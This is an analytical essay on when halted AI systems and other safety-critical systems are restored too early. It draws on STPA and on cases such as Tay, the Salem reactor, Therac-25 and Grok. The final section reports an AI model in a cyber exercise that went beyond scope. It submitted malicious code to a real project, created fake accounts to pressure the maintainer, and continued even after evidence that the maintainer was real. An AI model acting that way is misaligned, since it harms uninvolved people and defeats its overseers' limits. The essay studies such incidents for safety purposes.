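# Premature restoration of AI systems after incidents, pauses and rollbacks

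## Halting an AI system and putting it back into service

When an AI system misbehaves, its operators can withdraw it, return to an earlier version, limit what it may do or who may use it, or pause its training. Each of these measures is a halt, and lifting one, fully or partly, is a restoration. A restoration is premature, whether or not harm follows, if the evidence available at the time did not show that the operators had removed or contained the hazard.

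Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, went through a halt and an unplanned restoration within about a week. Microsoft meant it to chat with young people and get better at conversation with practice. Users deliberately taught it abuse, and it soon began denying the Holocaust and insulting women. Microsoft took it offline within a day and, as Ingram (2016) reported, said it was working on the problems. Peter Lee, the corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, then set a condition for the bot's return. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted him as saying that Tay would come back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent".

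Tay came back online on 30 March 2016. According to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, it fell into a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Then the posts stopped and the account went private. Microsoft said that Tay had been "inadvertently activated" during testing and that adjustments were still under way, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). The company had set a condition for Tay's return and did not claim to have met it. It made no public attempt to relaunch Tay after that, though it released a successor, Zo, in December 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

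### Kinds of halt, and what lifting each one means

| Halt | What the operators do | What restoration means |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Take the system away from its users | Give some or all users access again, to the same version or a changed one |
| Rollback | Replace the deployed version with an earlier one | Put the newer version, usually altered, back in place of the older |
| Restriction | Limit users, volume of use, features or purposes | Relax the limit or drop it |
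| Pause in training | Stop a training run | Restart the run, from its last saved state or an earlier one |

Restriction is by far the broadest of these. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists about fifteen kinds, from blocking individual users and capping prompts per hour to filtering outputs and cutting off a model's access to outside tools. For full shutdown, it lists market removal, powering off, decommissioning and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Only the moratorium's description includes a condition for ending the halt.

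In practice, a halt can begin as a restriction on some users and become a withdrawal for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that the AI company Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone.

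The return was uneven too. Matt O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 came back to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained open only to US organisations with government approval.

The evidence operators need before restoring an AI system depends on which version they are restoring. If they restore the faulty version unchanged, they have to justify it by changes in how it is deployed, such as different users, fewer permissions or closer monitoring. If they have changed the system, they need evidence that the change fixes the fault and has not introduced another. *Deployment Corrections* gives a hypothetical example in which attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters. The company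 withdraws its own model, trains its detection systems against the leaked one, tests whether this has solved the problem, perhaps with outside certifiers, and only then restores service.

The risk of loosening a restriction is easy to underrate because it looks like the mildest of the three. Months without an incident under a limit are weak evidence about what will happen without it. In another of the framework's invented cases, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts because users asked for more. The higher cap makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some of them run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company reinstates the earlier cap, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts it again. The scenario includes no test before this second loosening, even though the first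 one made the incident possible.

### Restoration as a control action

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, suits decisions of this sort. It rests on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works as designed. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) build the method around a loop. A *controller* (a person, an organisation or a program) issues commands, called *control actions*, to a process and gets *feedback* about what the process is doing. From the feedback and other information, the controller forms a *process model*, which *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes as "beliefs". The controller chooses its next command based on those beliefs, so a false belief can lead it to issue a dangerous command even when it is working correctly.

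The handbook gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors were expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

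For a halted AI system, the controller may be a company's release board or a regulator. Often there are several controllers, one above another, as the Commerce Department stood above Anthropic. The process is the AI system together with its users and whatever it can act on. Feedback comes from logs, user reports, the investigation and the tests. The controller's most important belief is that somebody has found the fault and dealt with it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider the method particularly useful here because an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

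Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and they hold that there are no others. Applied to a halt, they come out like this:

1. The controller does not halt a system that is doing damage.
2. The controller halts a system in circumstances where the halt is itself dangerous, for instance while an emergency service depends on it.
3. The controller halts the system too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as before a fallback is ready.
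4. The controller ends the halt too soon, or keeps it up too long.

The analysis covers premature restoration under either the fourth type or the third, depending on how the analyst models the halt. The fourth type only applies to actions with a duration, so it fits if the halt is a single continuous action that ends too soon. If "halt" and "restore" are two separate commands, each given at a moment, the third type fits, because the controller gave the restore command too early. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which can "stop braking too early" or, in a design with separate start and stop commands, receive the stop command too early.

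It does have to appear in one place or the other, though. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Their table of unsafe control actions has commands to kill a running instance of the model but none to restart one, and the column for actions that stop too soon or last too long is empty from top to bottom. A halt that ends too early therefore has no entry. Their safety constraints do deal with it: after losses caused by a model that had outgrown its safeguards, the company must "prohibit resumption of operation until safeguards have been validated". What is missing is the step from that rule to the particular command that would break it. (The study was exploratory, and it also found that developers' published frameworks name someone who may expand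 a deployment but nobody who may contract it.)

Such an entry is not hard to write. The method's standard form has five parts: who acts, which type of unsafe action it is, the command, the circumstances, and the hazard. Take an AI agent that its operators suspended for deleting files that were none of its business:

The company's release board gives the command to restore the agent too early, while the agent still deletes files outside its task whenever a command fails. The hazard is that an agent with write access alters systems beyond its task.

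The circumstances must describe the agent's actual state. Leveson and Thomas warn against describing a belief instead, such as "when the board wrongly thinks that engineers have fixed the agent". The belief belongs in the next step of the analysis, which covers why a board would give such a command.

Tay's return doesn't fit this form well because, according to Microsoft, nobody decided to bring it back. The handbook separately lists cases where the controller sends no command but the equipment responds as if it had. If that is what happened, Microsoft needed a barrier between its test set-up and Tay's live account, and better judgement about Tay's readiness would not have helped.

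### What makes a restoration premature

Whether a restoration command is unsafe in STPA depends on the true state of the system, whereas whether it is premature depends on the evidence operators have when they give it. If operators restore a system without investigating the fault, the restoration is premature even if the fault happens to be gone and no hazard remains. If they investigate thoroughly and run tests that any competent reviewer would accept, but the fault survives, their command is unsafe in STPA's sense but not premature.

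A decision to restore a system should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because the people deciding have nothing else to go on. The true state of the system becomes clear later, if at all, and good results are a poor guide to whether the decision was good. Suppose a company habitually restores its systems with a 30 per cent chance that the fault is still there, and a surviving fault causes visible harm within the first month one time in ten. About 97 in 100 restorations will look fine after a month, so a company that judged by results would conclude that it makes these decisions well, even though the fault remains in about 30 in 100.

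By the same reasoning, a single failure does not show that an operator decided badly. If the chance of a surviving fault is 1 per cent, even a careful operator will have a failure in a long enough run of restorations. Leveson and Thomas take a similar view of unsafe commands. An automatic brake that engages during take-off may do no harm, because the pilots notice and switch it off in time, but the designers should still prevent the command.

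Operators cannot meet this standard by failing to investigate, because the definition requires evidence that the hazard has been removed or contained, and a lack of evidence against restoring is not enough. The definition does not specify how strong the evidence must be. It seems reasonable to require much less for a bot that might spam its followers than for a model that can find exploitable flaws in other people's software. Because containment is sufficient, a model with a known weakness may be acceptable if only a few vetted users have access. A later failure is still a good reason to review the decision, since the review may uncover warnings that were available to the operators at the time.

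Tay's return was premature by this standard because Microsoft was still making its adjustments on 30 March and so had not met its own condition. It would have been premature even if everything Tay posted that morning had been harmless.

### Where the decision goes wrong

Most premature restorations that somebody does decide on can be traced to one of a few faults. Feedback may be missing, because nobody kept the logs or because the findings never reached the people deciding. The belief about the cause may be wrong, so that engineers repair something that had little to do with the incident. The patch may not work. Carlucci and colleagues list a simple case in which an administrator tightens an agent's permissions but the agent keeps using a stored credential from before the change.

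A test before a relaunch can be accurate and still fail to show that an AI system is safe, if what it measures correlates with safety only under test conditions. Leveson and Thomas mention a similar problem in aviation, where a sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero while the aircraft slides down the runway on locked wheels.

Pressure to restore makes all four more likely. It shortens the investigation and encourages people to settle for a cause that is easy to fix, a quick patch and an easy test. It can also act directly, since one of the causes that Carlucci and colleagues list is a controller who knows the safe course but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it. *Deployment Corrections* gives a reason to expect those consequences to become more serious. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that produced false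 information, after three days, so few customers had come to depend on either. Companies that halt a model built into other companies' products face those customers' losses as well as their own.

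## Restarting without knowing what failed: the Salem reactor in 1983

Feedback may not reach the people who decide on a restart. This happened in February 1983 at Salem Unit 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey run by the utility Public Service Electric and Gas. On 22 February the reactor's automatic shutdown failed, and operators shut it down by hand. Nobody noticed the failure, and the utility restarted the reactor the next day. The automatic shutdown failed again on 25 February.

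The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sent a task force to establish the facts and published the findings in a report, NUREG-0977. The NRC (1983) drew on that report in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, which said the restart after the first failure was "not adequately nor properly justified".

### The trip system

A reactor trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown. Control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, hang above the core on electrically powered drives. The power passes through two circuit breakers. If either opens, the drives lose power and the rods fall into the core.

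Each breaker at Salem had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment had a coil that held a latch in place while current flowed. When the protection system detected a dangerous condition, it cut the current, and the latch was supposed to release and open the breaker. The shunt trip opened the breaker when current reached a separate coil. An operator's manual trip used both devices, but the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, so a stuck latch could disable the automatic trip without disabling the manual one. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) described the same arrangement of trip signals in some other reactors' protection systems too.

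### Two failures in about fifty hours

Unit 1 was returning to power after refuelling. At 9.55 pm on 22 February, with the reactor at 20 per cent power, operators were switching its electrical supplies when one supply went dead. They lost a reactor coolant pump, the normal lighting, and the controls and instruments for the main feedwater pump then in use. Feedwater removes the reactor's heat by boiling in the steam generators. At 9.56 the water in one steam generator fell so low that the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither trip breaker opened.

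A supervisor had seen trouble coming and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back, according to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), a paper for the NRC's commissioners. The manual trip still worked, only 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. With so many alarms going off, nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed, and the plant's staff told the NRC that it had shut the reactor down.

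The best evidence that the automatic shutdown had failed was a printout from the plant's computer, which listed each signal and response with its time. Staff examined it the next day, but only to check the order of events, which looked normal because the breakers opened after the automatic signal. The times showed that the breakers opened only when the operator tripped them by hand, more than three seconds after the signal, when they should have opened almost at once. The reviewers concentrated on the electrical failure and the other problems they already knew about. That afternoon the plant's assistant general manager, convinced that staff had understood and corrected those problems, approved the restart.

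The NRC attributed the oversight to the plant's review procedures, which did not explicitly require anyone to interpret the timing. One commissioner, John Ahearne, wanted the letter to Biden to mention poor training in reading the printout as well. In systems-theoretic terms, the manager's process model was wrong even though the plant already had the feedback needed to correct it, so the restart was premature given the information available at the time.

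At 12.21 am on 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, low water in a steam generator again triggered the automatic shutdown signal, and again neither breaker opened. This time no electrical failure prompted an early manual trip. The operators spent about 25 seconds assessing the plant before they shut it down by hand, and afterwards they were still unsure whether the alarm had been genuine. Technicians traced the fault to the breakers' undervoltage attachments in about two hours. The next day, after questions from the NRC, the utility checked the printout from 22 February and found that the breakers had failed to open then too.

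Neither event did any harm, partly because the reactor was at low power. If a reactor of this type lost all its feedwater at full power, the NRC expected no damage as long as operators tripped it by hand within about a minute. After roughly a minute and a half, pressure could pass 3,200 pounds per square inch, above which valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, calculated that pressure at Salem would peak at about that level even without a manual trip. On either estimate, the utility had restarted a reactor whose safe shutdown might depend on how quickly operators tripped it by hand.

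### Worn latches and earlier warnings

Friction had stopped the latches from releasing. Dircks lists wear, dirt, poor lubrication, corrosion and nicks from repeated use as possible contributors. NRC staff thought the most probable cause was wear from frequent operation, and that proper maintenance would have kept the problem small. After a similar breaker failed at another plant in 1973, Westinghouse had issued bulletins recommending periodic maintenance, including lubrication. The utility said it had never known of them. But it had manuals that recommended preventive maintenance, and it did none on these breakers between installing them in 1976 and January 1983.

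By then there had been two warnings from Unit 2, the neighbouring reactor. One of its breakers failed a test in August 1982, and staff replaced a coil. Unit 2 had another breaker failure on 6 January 1983, this time during a real trip, but the second breaker opened and shut the reactor down. Staff responded by servicing Unit 1's breakers under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, who did not know about the company's own lubrication advice either. The work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so quality-assurance staff never reviewed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* suggests that an unapproved lubricant used in the servicing helped the breakers to stick.

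The breakers nevertheless passed their tests after the servicing, and both worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before the first failure. An intermittent fault can easily go undetected through a few successful tests or trips.

The routine tests were also poorly suited to finding faults in the undervoltage attachment, the part that failed. Every week staff opened the breakers with the shunt trip, the device that later worked on both nights. They tested the undervoltage attachment on only one breaker a month, so each breaker's automatic trip was tested once every two months. A long record of successful weekly tests was therefore almost no evidence that the attachment worked, and the repeated operation may have added to its wear.

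The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty, and the reactor stayed shut until the commissioners agreed to a restart that spring. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, was not persuaded that the utility had found and fixed the underlying causes.

### How a working backup hides a failure

A safe shutdown is weak evidence that every safeguard worked, and it becomes weaker as the backup becomes more reliable. Suppose staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that the automatic trip is broken, and that the manual trip works 99 times in 100. The reactor will shut down safely whenever the automatic trip works, and 99 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Learning only that the shutdown was safe should therefore lower the staff's estimate from 10 per cent to about 9.9 per cent.

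To learn more, staff have to find out which safeguard worked. On 22 February the only evidence was a printout showing that the breakers opened 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. Had the operator been four seconds quicker, the breakers would already have been open when the signal arrived, and the printout would have shown no trace of the fault. Even a good log is therefore sometimes insufficient, and staff have to test the main safeguard without the backup.

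One of the NRC's remedies made this problem more common. It required Salem's operators to trip the reactor by hand whenever they had positive indication of an automatic trip signal, without stopping to evaluate the rest of the plant. This is sensible because it saves seconds when the automatic trip fails. But it means that a manual trip will routinely follow soon after an automatic one, so reviewers depend even more on the exact times.

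### The post-trip review

By June 1983 the NRC also knew of problems with other models of breaker at the McGuire and San Onofre plants. A second task force studied what Salem implied for the rest of the industry, and the findings in its report, NUREG-1000, led to Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) In the letter, the NRC told reactor operators to ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of safety equipment, "are fully understood prior to plant restart". Utilities had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied.

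The letter also covered equipment records, testing after maintenance and the reliability of the trip system. For reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, it called for the automatic signal to operate the shunt trip too, so that one stuck latch would no longer disable a breaker's automatic trip.

NRC staff later put together detailed guidelines for the review from the best of the utilities' answers. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, a plant should meet four criteria before anyone authorises a restart:

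1. The reviewers have established the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events.
2. Staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause.
3. The reviewers have analysed the major safety systems and found that they responded within specified limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs far more often than expected.

If the plant misses any of these, an independent group with suitable authority and experience has to assess the event first.

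The third criterion would have caught the failure on 22 February. Salem's staff knew that the reactor had needed to trip because an electrical supply had failed, and the feedwater with it. But they never properly asked whether the protection system had then done its job.

The guidelines also say that the review's leader should be at least a shift supervisor and should hold, or have held, a senior operator's licence for the plant. The second reviewer should be a shift technical advisor or an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves during disturbances. Either reviewer can block the restart until the independent group has looked at the event.

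Formal qualifications may not be enough, as the NRC found when it examined Salem's new procedure in March 1983. The procedure assigned the review to two people with senior licences, who had to attach the computer printout to their report and note any expected alarms that had not appeared. Dircks records that NRC staff still doubted whether these reviewers could interpret the timings, even after training on the February printouts. The utility agreed that an instrument supervisor who knew how fast each piece of equipment should respond would read the printout before every restart. This supports Ahearne's point about training, since telling reviewers to check the times achieves little if they don't know what the times should be.

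Plants also had to preserve the physical evidence for an independent assessment, which had not happened at Salem. Shortly after the second failure, staff there lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and nobody could make those fail again. The remaining one was damaged before consultants could inspect it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lesson about logs applies well to AI systems. An AI system may also have several safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests, an output filter, an automated monitor, limited permissions and a person watching. If the last of these stops an incident, the others may have failed without anyone noticing.

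Suppose an AI agent tries to copy customer records to an outside server, and an engineer happens to notice and cuts off its access before any data leaves the company. If the operators review only the damage, they will find none, and if they review only the agent, they may correctly explain why it tried. They still need to know whether the monitor raised an alert, and whether it did so before the engineer stepped in. To find out, they need time-stamped records of the agent's actions, the monitor's decisions and every human intervention, as well as the exact version of the model and its instructions. Somebody who knows how the monitor should behave has to read those records before the agent goes back into service. Without the records, the operators cannot assume that the monitor worked.

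The comparison with AI models does not hold for repairs. A breaker's latch has a known function, and engineers can take it apart, look for wear and measure forces. Westinghouse said that a new breaker should need no more than 31 ounces of force to open, and when consultants checked six of Salem's breakers, one needed 38. The utility could fit new attachments, each of which the manufacturer had tested 25 times. A model's learned behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical values that training adjusts together. Researchers can sometimes link activity inside a model to a particular behaviour, but they have no equivalent of the 31-ounce limit for checking that the behaviour has gone. The filters, permissions and stored passwords around a model are ordinary software, and engineers can inspect those much as they would a breaker.

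Salem's technicians altered the evidence when they lubricated the failed parts. AI operators can avoid this by saving an exact copy of the model that misbehaved before they change anything.

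## Declaring the root cause found

At Salem, the staff did not know that a safeguard had failed. Operators can also know that something has gone wrong, investigate it, and settle on a cause they have not established. This happened several times with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), explained the overdoses at the time.

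### The Therac-25

The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times higher, because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment, and if it was in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam could reach the patient. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

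On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped for minor reasons. It stopped the same way on all five attempts. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads for a typical single dose.

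AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a brief fault in one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. When they wired that fault into the equipment, they found that one wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the position. This was a real weakness and worth fixing, but they had no evidence that it had caused the accident. AECL wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "can only suspect" the cause.

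In the meantime AECL had told users to check the turntable by eye. In September 1985 it changed the switch assembly and some of the software, then told users they could return to normal procedures. It also told hospitals that the changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

Even a perfect repair could not have justified that figure. Removing one cause of an accident leaves all the others, so a 100,000-fold improvement was possible only if the switches had accounted for at least 99.999 per cent of the risk. If AECL had been 90 per cent sure of its diagnosis, there would have been a 10 per cent chance that the real fault was untouched, and the expected risk would have fallen only about tenfold. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the company may have combined the switch's failure rate with those of other interlocks. Such calculations typically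 treat failures as independent and leave out whatever is hard to quantify, in this case the software.

AECL had also left software errors out of its original safety analysis in 1983. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that when the accidents began, investigators assumed a hardware cause and looked only at hardware.

The claimed improvement was unproven, but it made the next accident harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a modified machine. The hospital asked AECL about it, and AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the injury. As Leveson and Turner recount, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the claimed improvement of "five orders of magnitude".

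The next overdose happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, realised she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain, and showed a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the overdose.

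The centre shut the machine down the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing it and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked about other overdoses and was told AECL knew of none. The engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found no sign of one. Hager found the calibration satisfactory, and on 7 April the centre put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed a second patient, who died on 1 May.

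Ruling out an electrical problem had left the first patient's burns unexplained. The day of testing was also weak evidence, because nobody knew what triggered the message. The restoration was premature because the centre put an unchanged machine back into use without knowing what had gone wrong. But AECL deserves much of the blame, because it knew about Hamilton and had received Yakima's letter, and the centre had neither piece of evidence.

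### Two software faults

After the second overdose, Hager immediately stopped using the machine. He and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54. They found that it depended on typing speed, so a slow typist could have tested the machine for months without seeing it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

Once an operator had entered a prescription, the software spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steered the beam. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it check only during the first part. If the operator changed X-ray to electrons later in the eight seconds, the routine that moved the turntable registered the change but the routine that set the beam did not. The patient then received a beam set for X-rays with the turntable in position for electrons.

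This time the cause was certain, because Hager could reproduce the failure at will. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry. Hospitals kept treating patients while AECL began negotiating a longer list of repairs with the FDA.

On 17 January 1987 a second patient at Yakima received an overdose, caused by a different software fault. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator gave the command to continue at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient.

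Leveson and Turner think that a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well, because the machine's behaviour and the injury were similar to those at Yakima. AECL had reason to wonder about the cause in 1986, because the Hamilton machine had shown a different error message from the one at Tyler, so the fault Hager found did not obviously explain the Hamilton overdose.

### When containment can replace diagnosis

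Operators who cannot find the cause of a failure sometimes fix everything that might have caused it. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, withdrew its Comets. Investigators could not establish the cause, though they thought fire was the most likely, and the navy was still raising the wreckage. So engineers modified the aircraft to deal with "every possibility that imagination has suggested", in the words of official advice to the minister. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

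Government researchers then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it again and again to simulate flying. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation had caused cracks to spread from the corners of openings in the cabin, and the wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of damage. De Havilland had thought the cabin safe because a test section had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But the company had earlier pressurised that section to about twice the normal level, which happened to make its metal more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft airlines flew.

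The modifications could address only the causes that the engineers had thought of. None of them would have kept the passengers alive if the cabin had burst for another reason.

Boeing's 787 also returned to service without a settled cause, but that decision was easier to defend. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan, and the plane made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing had estimated that such a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had two failures in fewer than 100,000 hours.

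Like the Comet's engineers, Boeing's listed possible causes. They identified about 80 and changed the battery and its charger to address them. They also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a pipe that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft. Flights resumed in late April 2013. American investigators later concluded that a short circuit inside a cell had started the Boston fire, but neither they nor Japanese investigators could establish what had caused such a short circuit. In January 2014 a cell overheated in another 787, parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the enclosure contained the damage. The changes had not eliminated battery failures, but they had made them much less dangerous.

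Engineers could rely on containment without a diagnosis here because they knew the harm would be a battery fire and that the fire, whatever its cause, would be inside the box. They could also test the box by making a battery fail inside it, and the aircraft had other sources of power in flight. The Comet had no equivalent, since nothing can contain the break-up of a pressurised cabin in mid-air.

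AECL eventually adopted containment too, announcing in February 1987 a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had both asked in 1985 for an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL had not provided one. The check would have helped whether the switches or the software were to blame.

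The barrier has to be independent of the fault, though. If the same software controls a machine and decides when to stop it, one error can defeat both functions. In *The Therac-25*, her thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observed that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

### Grok's two explanations in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. The change instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

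xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. These measures fitted the diagnosis. An employee had got past the existing review, and it was not the first time: in February xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

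On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies that afternoon. xAI said on 12 July that an update to software outside the language model had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and Grok joined in when users posted extremist material.

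In May a person deliberately changed the prompt, while in July, by xAI's account, a software update accidentally added to it. A rule about employees' edits would not necessarily have covered the update. But in both cases new instructions reached a bot with a huge audience before anyone had adequately tested how it would behave with them. If xAI had described the cause in May as "instructions can go live without a test of the bot's behaviour", the obvious remedy would have been to test every change, whatever its origin, which would have had a fair chance of preventing the July posts.

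The other two promises did not prevent the posts either. Monitoring can only limit the damage after posts appear, and the update was live for 16 hours. Publishing the prompt may even have misled outsiders about the cause. Many blamed a recently added line that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July but later blamed different ones.

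The July explanation had better evidence than AECL's microswitch theory. xAI said it had experimented with removing parts of the instructions and had identified the lines responsible. It did not publish the results, so outsiders could not check them. xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but that does not follow from such experiments. They can show that the bot misbehaves only when certain lines are present, yet a different model given the same lines might have misbehaved less severely. To find out whether Grok's training contributed, xAI would have had to test the same lines on a different model.

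A few days later xAI reported another problem, with its newest model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". Removing the old instructions could not have prevented this, because the answer came from what people had written online about the incident.

### Why causes are hard to establish in trained models

Because a prompt is short, engineers can test its effect by deleting a line and running the model again. The effects of training are much harder to trace. A model's behaviour depends on its input and on tendencies it has learned, and researchers may have to train the model again with something changed to test a theory about those tendencies properly. The same input can also produce different behaviour from one run to the next, so a single successful or failed attempt to reproduce an incident means little,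 and researchers need to measure how often the behaviour occurs over many runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced these difficulties after an incident in 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had been giving Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)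 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so the obvious explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If so, AISI could prevent another attack by telling the model that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that theory.

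When the record of a long task outgrows what a model can take in, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times with each of nine amounts of evidence, using another program to imitate the internet so that the model's actions could not reach anybody. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the exercise's scope.

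Once the researchers had added about four of the facts, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, which stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

An operator who had accepted the obvious explanation would therefore have corrected the model's information and left the behaviour intact, much as AECL corrected the switches. The mistake about "personas" may still have contributed. A model may not be guided during a task by what it says when asked directly, and Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on. But the false belief seems to be at least partly a product of the attack. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when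 asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file that showed only that the project used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do.

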